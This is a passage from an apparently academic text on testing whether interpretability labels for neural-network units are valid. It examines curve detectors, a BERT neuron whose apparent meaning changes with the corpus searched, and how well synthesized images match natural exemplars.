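Purity is harder to establish than causality, because some of the weaker activations could come from a second function. The curve detector 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues randomly sampled photographs from across its full range of activations. The highest activations came from clear curves at the expected orientation, and the weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation.

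Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs, drawn in equal numbers from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated well by activation, but he labelled many photographs that excited the unit as opposing curves or unrelated images.

How much this matters depends on how one counts. By number of cases, the strong activations are so rare that they disappear from the graph, and most of the photographs labelled as curves fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues gave no precision-recall curve for this reason, since labelling errors in that large group could dominate the result. They preferred to weight each activation by its size:

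contribution = activation × probability of that activation

Expected activation weights each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as one of 50 that occurs once in a hundred. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation.

The other 45% came from photographs in which Cammarata, labelling blind, had seen no suitable curve. He and his colleagues put this down to labelling errors and noisy images. After hundreds of photographs, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Attribution revealed subtle curves he had missed in many of the photographs. They concluded that in these cases the unit was better than a human at detecting curves.

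They may be right, but attribution is a poor way to check. The weights into 3b:379 form an arc, so multiplying them by the activations in the layer below will tend to produce an arc-like pattern whenever the unit fires. A fairer check would be to have new labellers look for faint curves in a mixture of photographs that did and did not excite the unit. Without that check, the evidence that the unit responds only to curves is good at high activations and much weaker at low ones.

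### Units that passed on drawings and failed on photographs

Drawn curves can mislead too. They made unit 4a:406, in the next layer, look like a detector of upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues decided that "tilted circle in three dimensions" was the better label.

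A separate team had faced the same problem two years earlier. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet, an older image classifier, 362 drawn shapes from experiments on V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. They fitted a model of V4 neurons to each unit's responses. The model predicts a strong response when a shape's boundary has a particular curvature at a particular position around its centre.

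Many units fitted the model well, and two controls showed that the model does not fit just any set of responses. In an untrained network with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each trained unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07.

One of the best fits was unit 113 in the second convolutional layer. Its responses correlated 0.78 with those of a detector for sharp points facing the upper left. But the photographs that excited it most contained lines at one orientation, and textures running across that orientation suppressed it. The unit had responded to the pointed shapes because they had long edges at that orientation. Moving the shapes 13 pixels to the left reduced its overall response only to 87% of the maximum, but its new ranking of the shapes barely correlated with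 the earlier one.

The photographs and the shifted shapes exposed this mistake, but the untrained network and the shuffled responses could not have, because an orientation detector passes both controls. In layers three to five, the results from the photographs more often agreed with the curvature model.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The methods so far all involve showing the network an image and recording what happens, but the weights can be read without any input. Olah and colleagues found that each curve unit in mixed3b receives strong positive weights from simpler curve units in the previous layer, and that these weights lie along an arc. At each point of the arc, the mixed3b unit responds to a small curve that follows the tangent. Simpler units with the opposite orientation inhibit it. From one mixed3b curve unit to the next, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the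 orientation of the curve the unit detects.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the computation back to the first layers, where edge filters combine into simple lines, which then combine into lines and early curves. One of them then used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand, without looking at the original weights. The small network has around 50,000 parameters, but far fewer had to be worked out separately because the same pattern repeats at every orientation.

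The artificial units responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones do, over a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the described algorithm can detect curves. It is weaker evidence of generality, because the artificial units did not share the natural units' tolerance of colour and texture. The natural units also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain, and a rare second function could depend on those weights.

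This comparison measured activations, so it does not show how much the classifier's accuracy depends on curve detection. Measuring that would require disabling the natural units, connecting the artificial ones in their place and checking how much of the lost accuracy returned. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments for curve detectors, but none of them involves removing the units either. The evidence that the network uses them is their connections, described above, to shape units in later layers, and these connections don't show how often the final answer depends on curves.

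### The missing orientations

To test the family claim, Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excited one curve unit and rotated them step by step. As that unit's activation fell, the next unit's rose. Drawn curves produced the same pattern, except for two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two different orientations, partly filled the gaps.

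Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing orientations. She first corrected a normalization step in a publicly available copy of the network, because it differed slightly from the original and significantly changed the network's behaviour. She then repeated the drawn-curve tests on the autoencoder features. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps.

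Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that was still double. She suspected that the double feature was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the single features' maximum activations rose. This is a useful test because we would expect changes in these directions if the double feature were an error.

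These results suggest that the family claim holds better for features than for units. They also weaken the purity claim for the wider family, since some of the responses that complete the family came from units with mixed functions. Gorton presented the findings as examples from a very early report, not a systematic survey. She compared the features with neurons but not with random combinations of the same neurons, so the paper doesn't show how often an arbitrary mixture of curve units would appear to fill a gap.

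A second method separated curves from lines without anyone sorting them by hand. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a dictionary on mixed3b's activations for rotated and reflected versions of the same images. The features fell into families that matched the earlier labels, and curves and lines had distinct patterns of symmetry. We would expect this if the labels are right, because half a turn changes how an arc looks but not how a straight line looks.

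Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether separate curve detectors are the right things to count. They searched for blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, and the position of the activation within the block showed which way the curve faced. On this account, the network represents orientation as one continuous quantity, and the ten units and Gorton's features each respond to part of its range.

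Fel and colleagues rotated a drawn curve through a full turn and split the block's response into components that repeat once, twice or three times per turn. These accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second component stays the same when the curve turns by 180 degrees, and they use it to explain why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat every half turn.

Such a decomposition can find components in almost anything, so they ran a matched control. They kept the once-per-turn part of the input, replaced the rest with equally strong random noise, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third components each fell to 0.04%. This rules out noise and the method itself as the source of the extra components. The control does not test whether the block also responds to lines or angles, so it adds little to the discriminant evidence from 2020.

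None of this contradicts the claim that 3b:379 responds to curves, but it suggests that "curve detector" describes what one unit does better than it describes how the network categorizes visual input.

### How independent were the tests?

Cammarata and colleagues argued that if every perspective on a neuron gives the same account, they are unlikely to have missed something big. That depends on how much the perspectives share, and in their work most tests borrowed something from another:

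| Test | Images | What it took from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Built from the unit's own gradients | Nothing |
| Photographs from the whole activation range | ImageNet | Nothing |
| Blind labels | ImageNet | A definition of "curve" based on the optimized image |
| Attribution | ImageNet, displayed by optimization | The weights and the optimization procedure |
| Rotated photographs | ImageNet | Photographs chosen because they excited a curve unit |
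| Drawn curves and angles | The researchers' own program | The choice of orientation and curvature, suggested by photographs |
| Reading the weights | None | Labels for earlier units, based largely on optimized images |

Cammarata labelled the photographs without seeing the activations, but he knew the hypothesis and categorized each photograph by comparing it with the unit's optimized image, so the labelling was less independent than "blind" suggests. He and his colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance, so most of the later tests examined an idea they already held. Many of the same people also did the later work. Cammarata and Olah co-wrote both the 2020 and 2021 studies, Cammarata also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, and Gorton thanks Olah for advice and reuses the drawn curves.

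Independent evidence is more limited. Pospisil and colleagues worked separately and took their hypothesis from biology, but they studied a different network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports features in the second layer of a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover all angles. This finding supports the view that image networks commonly develop curve detectors, but it relies on the same drawn-curve test.

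Even so, the shared assumptions weaken this case less than they weakened the case for the clock label. The drawn angles did not come from the photographs and could have contradicted the curve hypothesis, and the rebuilt circuit could have failed to detect curves. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the case has strong convergent and some discriminant evidence, though the comparison with other shapes relies mainly on one method.

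Curves are also an unusually easy trait to test. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), curve detectors are unsurprising because biologists had already found them in animals and it is easy to guess how a network would build and use them. This makes the label more likely to be true before any test. In the earlier arithmetic, an interpretation that starts at 50% instead of 20% reaches 80% after a single acceptance. Familiarity with curve detectors also makes it easier for researchers to see curves where they expect them.

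A program can vary a curve's orientation and radius continuously, and it can draw the main alternative features (lines, angles and circles) as easily. The units also lie only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace the weights back to it. The ten units were not a random sample, however, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's warning that hand-picked units may be atypical.

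The same tests are already laborious for a dog-head unit in InceptionV1, for which Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from a three-dimensional model. For a neuron in a language model, researchers usually have no equivalent of a curvature setting to adjust, and the label depends much more on which texts they happen to search.

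## A BERT neuron whose meaning changes with the text searched

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) called each number a neuron and used exemplar search to find out what individual neurons stand for. Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret. Among a collection of questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, including Eric Clapton's "Angel".

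They then searched other texts using the same BERT model. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for neuron 221 began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In online novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

This is closer to a test of reliability than of validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale, because the method, the neuron and the supposed trait all stayed the same. The song label still failed this test. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the misleading examples came from real datasets, so exemplar search can go wrong without artificial inputs.

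### Neurons against random directions

To see how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. They ran each sentence through BERT and recorded the last layer's activations at a marker that BERT places before the first word. For a given neuron, they took the ten sentences from each corpus that activated it most.

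They did the same for directions with random weights, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. For each set, two annotators noted any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or just a similar length. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
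|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sets from neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 sets from random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 random sets of sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

In the bottom row, both annotators found a pattern in a neuron's top sentences about 5.7 times as often as in random sentences (0.80 versus 0.14), so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. A researcher who had run only this comparison could have concluded that BERT's neurons have meanings.

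The random directions are the discriminant test. Researchers drew them at random after BERT was trained, so training could not have reserved one for song titles. If finding a pattern were evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own, annotators should have found patterns less often for random directions than for neurons. Instead, the rate was 0.82 for random directions and 0.80 for neurons, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. A researcher who thought a set of sentences equally likely to have come from a neuron or a random direction should therefore, after finding a pattern, put the probability of a neuron at 49%.

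The samples are small, and Shi and colleagues note that the paper reports no confidence intervals. Treating the sets as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.26 for the ratio. Even at the top of that range, finding a pattern in a set would raise the probability that it came from a neuron only from 50% to 56%. A later section covers similar controls that researchers have since run on sparse autoencoder features.

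The ratio compares how often people find *some* pattern. It does not measure whether a particular description is right, or whether BERT uses the neuron, which would take an intervention to test. It also doesn't rule out that neurons are better than random directions in some respect, because a yes-or-no judgement about ten sentences is too coarse to pick up a small difference.

Single units do seem to differ slightly from random mixtures of units, at least in newer models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied twelve language models, not including BERT, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit in one model with the unit in another that correlated with it best, and measured the correlation again on new sentences. Then they rotated one model's activations at random, which replaces every unit with a mixture of units but leaves the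 distances between sentences unchanged. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell for every pair of models. Single units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, slightly better than the random mixtures did. But the best rotation they could find did much better than the original units.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. The first is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. The Quora questions furthest along a direction may therefore have nothing in common with the sentences from novels that are furthest along it.

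Quite different sentences can activate the same neuron about equally strongly. When pairs of corpora were compared for each neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time. This weakens the objection that only the corpus with the highest activations shows what the neuron really detects.

Separate regions explain why the patterns conflict, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise mainly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours. They tested this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means that the two distributions are identical, the score averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference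 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both scores are close to zero, so the test only weakly supports the explanation.

A few unusual sentences also ranked in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The three most frequent questions all quote a title or a lyric, as the song questions for neuron 221 do, so the tendency of such questions to rank highly may partly explain the song label. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most unusual 1% or 10% of questions.

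The third explanation is annotator error. Some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per direction as others. But annotator error can't be the main cause, because the annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sets.

Some directions do keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs.

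That 1.9% is further above chance than it looks, because the 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus. About 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four corpora. If the corpora were unrelated, multiplying the single-corpus rates would give about 0.06%. Still, only about one in fourteen of the relationships in a typical corpus held in all four. These mostly involved very common words such as "can", "are" and "she", and none was as specific as the meaning "songs".

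### Stability within a dataset and across datasets

More recent work has tried to put numbers on how far a label depends on the data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as choosing, from a list of concepts C, the one that best matches a unit's activity. If the match is an accuracy measured on n randomly drawn inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every concept's measured accuracy lies within

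√(ln(2|C| ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.01.

They also resample the dataset 100 times, label the unit each time, and collect the most common labels until these account for 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, assuming that the right concept is on the list of candidates and matches the unit better than every other concept by some margin.

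Both guarantees assume that the inputs come from a single distribution, so the "true value" may hold only for Quora questions. Resampling the 164,246 questions would probably give neuron 221 the same song label nearly every time. The same limit applies to the paper's opening example, a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but really responds to one hospital's markings. If the opacity and the markings occur together in the dataset, they will also occur together in every resampled version.

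*Certified Circuits* (2026) tests whether circuits in image models are stable across datasets by finding each circuit again on altered or unusual versions of the same classes. Circuits chosen for their stability generally overlapped more across datasets than ordinary ones did, although on one dataset both kinds varied widely.

Consistent results across datasets are not enough to validate an interpretation either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined a small set of neurons that earlier work had linked to a language model making things up. The neurons detected this in two models and on several sets of questions, which gave the finding convergent support. But other checks indicated that different neurons could detect it too, so the claim that these particular neurons are special did not hold up. The paper proposes testing on several datasets, resampling, and baselines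 for interventions as a minimum standard for such claims.

### Looking below the top ten

Searching more corpora still leaves out everything below the top ten. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a unit that is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. People who see only the three active pictures will give the labels "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. Over all six pictures, the Jaccard index is 1 for "pet" and 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 for "animal".

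They then checked whether 18 scoring methods would penalize labels that were clearly too narrow or too broad. Only five did so reliably. The common compromise of mixing top inputs with a random sample failed this test.

Checking a label against a whole dataset requires people to judge every image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this work by showing raters more of the images likely to affect the result and giving those images less weight in the calculation. They compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image models. The best method's labels had an average correlation with activation of only about 0.19. Rating errors partly explain the low correlation, since raters got about 13% of judgements wrong in a trial. The researchers also suspect that labels based on the images that activate a neuron most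 are too specific to fit its weaker activations. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that accuracy stayed high across all activation strengths for the most interpretable sparse autoencoder features, but dropped sharply for the others as activations weakened.

The lowest activations can be informative too. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units that respond when something is absent. The images that activate such a unit most cannot reveal what that something is, because they don't contain it. The researchers pasted a small patch into a corner of the 100 images that activated each unit most. In the image classifier VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch of the kind that activated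 the unit least. The random patch controls for the disturbance that any patch causes. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer.

One unit that helped recognize border collies seemed to respond to the absence of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The experiment is good evidence that certain patches suppress the units. But the label "Leonberger" comes from looking at a few extreme examples in one dataset, as does neuron 221's song label.

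### Testing a label on new inputs

Another remedy is to generate inputs outside the dataset. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses an image generator to create pictures from a label, then counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. The top images for one neuron had suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Of the pictures generated from each label, 26% passed the threshold for the first and 98% for the second.

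Across a whole layer, the method's labels averaged 73%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. The average was 86% after excluding labels that the test had rejected, but 73% is a fairer comparison.

New pictures can also repeat the original confusion. An image generator given the words "curly dense coat" will probably produce a dog, and one given "clock" will probably produce something round. A discriminant test would need pictures of smooth-coated dogs as well.

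A unit can also fail to respond to inputs that fit its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, without giving the model a label. Of 1,347 features that had scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor resemblance to the real examples did not explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

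The most useful new sentences for neuron 221 would separate each corpus's subject from its style. A researcher could write a question about a song without quoting its title, a question that quotes the title of a film, and an account of an event that gives its date but is written in the style of a novel. If the film question activated the neuron as strongly as the song questions do, "songs" would be the wrong label even for Quora.

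## Synthesized images compared with natural images

Neuron 221's song label depended on which texts Bolukbasi and colleagues searched. An optimized image doesn't depend on such a search. If the image shows the same thing as the photographs that most activate a unit, the label is less likely to be an accident of the dataset.

Researchers often judge by eye whether synthesized and natural images agree. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, synthesizes images for directions fitted to six concepts, including cars, cats and pool tables, and describes the images as consistent with the most typical photographs. This description may well be right, but people find a cat in an image more easily when they know it is meant to contain one.

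### Comparing activations layer by layer

Robert Geirhos and colleagues replaced this visual judgement with a measurement in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class of object, so the correct interpretation is known. They synthesized images for a class, fed them into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. If an image synthesized for the cat class captures what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs.

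The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations in a layer. Geirhos and colleagues computed it for two photographs of the same class (r_same), for photographs of different classes (r_diff), and for a photograph and a synthesized image of the same class (r_syn). They then rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_syn − r_diff) ÷ (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the synthesized image resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, and a score of 0 means it resembles the photograph no more than a picture of something else would. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so the comparison covered ten randomly drawn classes, with ten synthesized images for each. Similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity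 measures gave the same pattern.

This comparison is convergent and discriminant at once. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the class would be the trait and the two kinds of image would be the methods:

| Images compared | Trait | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of cats | Same | Same | 1 |
| Photographs of a cat and an airplane | Different | Same | 0 |
| Photograph of a cat, synthesized cat | Same | Different | Near 0 in most layers |
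| Photograph of an airplane, synthesized cat | Different | Different | Not part of the check |

A synthesized image of a cat scores above 0 only if it resembles photographs of cats more than photographs of different things resemble each other. This is Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, and the synthesized images fail it in most layers. Without the baseline of similarity between photographs of different things, a researcher could have taken any positive correlation for agreement.

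The missing score in the last row matters, though, because synthesized images might all differ from photographs in the same way, such as in their colours. A synthesized cat could then score 0 and still resemble photographs of cats more than photographs of airplanes, so it would fail the third criterion but pass the second.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar image would score as badly as the synthesized ones. They compared photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Two photographs of the same class from these collections still produced much more similar activations than a photograph and a synthesized image did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result.

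Position might explain part of this result. The correlation compares activations at each place in the image, and synthesized images often repeat one pattern across the frame, whereas photographers tend to put the subject near the middle. A synthesized image could therefore contain the same features as a natural image but in different places. Averaging each channel over the whole image before correlating would show how much position matters.

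Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesized images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The evidence is strongest in the middle layers, because they accept that a good synthesized image might differ from a photograph in the simple features that early layers detect. Their comparison covers only class units in one network. Passing it also would not validate a unit's label, because a synthesized image can reproduce a confound in the photographs, such as the grass that appears with cows.

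### What a maximum leaves open

A more general difficulty is that an optimized image approximates only the highest point of a unit's activation function. Suppose that two units respond only to how round a shape is, on a scale x from 0 to 1:

A(x) = x¹⁰

B(x) = x^(1/10)

A and B both reach their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect optimizer would return the same circle for both. They differ everywhere in between. For a half-round shape (x = 0.5), A's activation is about 0.001 and B's is about 0.93. A detects nearly perfect circles, while B responds to almost anything with a slight curve.

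Someone who knows only the two extremes has to make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, that prediction is wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them. Someone who always answers 0.5, without looking at any image, is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a function's maximum and minimum does not, in general, make its other activations predictable. For any prediction rule based on these extremes, and any function in one of several broad families, including neural networks, the same family contains a function with the same extremes in the same places for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the function's range. Knowing the extremes does not even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees exist only under very strong assumptions, for example that the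 function is a straight line with a single input.

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often training produces pairs like A and B. Geirhos and colleagues found weak evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people's predictions tended to be more accurate when the gradient changed direction less at the start of optimization (the correlation between the angle of change and accuracy was –0.36). But accuracy had no such relationship with a measure of how straight the whole path was. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesized images are unrelated to its normal behaviour.

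Exemplar search has the same limitation. The top photographs pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are photographs, but they also come from near the maximum. Units A and B would rank any collection of shapes in the same order, so the search would return the same top twenty for both.

### Can people predict activations from the images?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use synthesized or natural images to predict how a unit in InceptionV1 would respond. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The images were either all natural or all synthesized. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose the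 one they thought activated it strongly.

In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with synthesized ones, both well above chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, so the possibility that hand-picked units are atypical is less of a concern for this task. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison online with 130 people per condition and found a wider gap, 84% against 65%.

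Natural images had an advantage because they came from the same dataset and the same end of the unit's range as the correct answers. On Campbell and Fiske's scale, the 92% is closer to reliability, while the 82% reflects agreement between different methods. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to prefer natural images for this purpose, but the test is still not independent of them.

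The task also required little discrimination. The unit responds to arcs, but someone who thought it responded to clocks would still correctly choose a photograph of a clock over one of a forest.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The copies differed only in what the patch covered, so it helped to know which part of the photograph activated the unit, such as a dog's eye or its whole face. Synthesized images should be especially helpful in this task because optimization supplies causal evidence.

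The experiment covered 18 units, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image:

| Reference images | Two photographs, lab | Two photographs, online | Two covered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92% | 84% | 66–67% |
| Synthesized | 82% | 65% | 67% |
| Five natural, four synthesized | – | – | 66–67% |
| None | Near 50% | – | 60% |

Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than natural ones did. People with no reference images were already right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been right about 63% of the time. The patch was 40% as wide as the image, so the task could not test knowledge of fine details. Still, the results show no sign that people gain causal insight from synthesized images, which is the usual reason for recommending optimization.

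### Do the two kinds of image work better together?

Defenders of synthesized images can reply that nobody meant them to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* presented them as one building block among several, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend combining them with dataset examples and using the images to explore ideas rather than confirm them.

The third row of the table tests this reply. People who saw five natural and four synthesized images did about as well as people who saw nine of one kind. Because each synthesized image replaced a natural one, the experiment cannot show whether adding nine synthesized images to nine natural ones would help. Lack of expertise probably wasn't the obstacle, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

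Combining the methods can correct errors that only one of them makes, but it can't provide information that both leave out. For units A and B, the synthesized image and the top photographs would agree perfectly, yet a researcher couldn't use them to tell the units apart. Measuring both units' responses to a few half-round shapes would distinguish them.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that this limitation affects people's predictions too. They ran the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 participants. Natural images helped more than synthesized ones in every model tested with both. Accuracy with natural images was around 80% but fell sharply when the photographs to be judged came from less extreme parts of a unit's range, evidently because knowing the top of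 the range didn't tell people enough about the rest.

They also checked whether units that were easy to understand from natural images were easy to understand from synthesized ones. The two scores correlated moderately in a few models, but there was no general trend. Noise may partly explain this, since each score came from only 30 answers, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a unit with clear exemplars will also have a clear synthesized image.

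### Newer ways of synthesizing images

Some of these failures could come from poor optimization rather than from image synthesis itself. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that older methods often do badly even by their own standard. They synthesized images for the class units of ResNet50, another image classifier, and ran them through the network. ResNet50 assigned 21% of the images from the standard method to the intended class, and 29% of those from MACO, a 2023 refinement. It classified one MACO image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" ranked second. Such an image may activate its target unit, but it is a discriminant failure because it activates another class's unit more.

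Optimization can also fail to find the image that activates a unit most strongly. Across 90 units inside the network, an image synthesized by the standard method activated the unit more strongly than one of its 50 top natural images in only about 31% of comparisons.

VITAL adjusts an image to closely match the distribution of activations that 50 reference images produce in several layers, rather than to maximize activation. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the right class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized 67% of them, compared with 7% for the standard method and 69% for real photographs.

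For units inside the network, however, the reference images are the patches of photographs that activate the unit most. VITAL therefore starts from exemplar search, and its images resemble the exemplars by design. Görgün and colleagues give more weight to activations that are relevant to the unit, which helps remove unrelated backgrounds. But if all the exemplars for the clock detector were clocks, the synthesized image would probably look like a clock too. In part of their 58-person study, participants rated how well each image matched the unit's top patches. A high rating is a reason to trust the optimizer, but it isn't independent support for a label.

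Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared exemplar search with three synthesis methods on the same features from the vision model DINOv3. They argue that each established method has its own bias. Besides the familiar limits of exemplar search and optimization, they point out that methods that work through a text prompt miss whatever is hard to put into words. They propose sampling images from a whole distribution instead:

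q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(β·a(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, a(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours images that activate the feature. When β is 0, the result is a random natural image. Intermediate values could show what activates the feature moderately, which neither the top photographs nor an optimized image can show. The method, EnergyDPS, approximates this distribution by steering an image generator towards higher activation at each step.

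In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues tuned the synthesis methods to produce roughly the same activation as the top four photographs, so the results still concern the upper end of the activation range. Human raters who did not know which method had produced which images scored 100 random features for clarity from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and a prompt-based method 1.95. The raters rated only synthesized images, so the scores are evidence that EnergyDPS produces clearer images, but not that its images agree more closely with the photographs.

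In another experiment, they held a feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while pushing the generator increasingly strongly towards a fixed text prompt. The content of the images changed considerably, although the feature responded about equally to all of them. The prompt determined much of what a person would see, and without a prompt the generator's training photographs could have a similar influence. Changing one property of the image at a time, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawn curves, would help show which parts of the picture the feature responds to.

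## Class-selective units and the effect of removing them

Knowing what activates a unit does not establish whether the network needs it. Two 2018 studies of image classifiers seemed to disagree about the importance of units that respond mainly to a single class of image. One found that these units matter no more than other units. The other found that removing one can badly damage the network's accuracy on particular classes.

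### A selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

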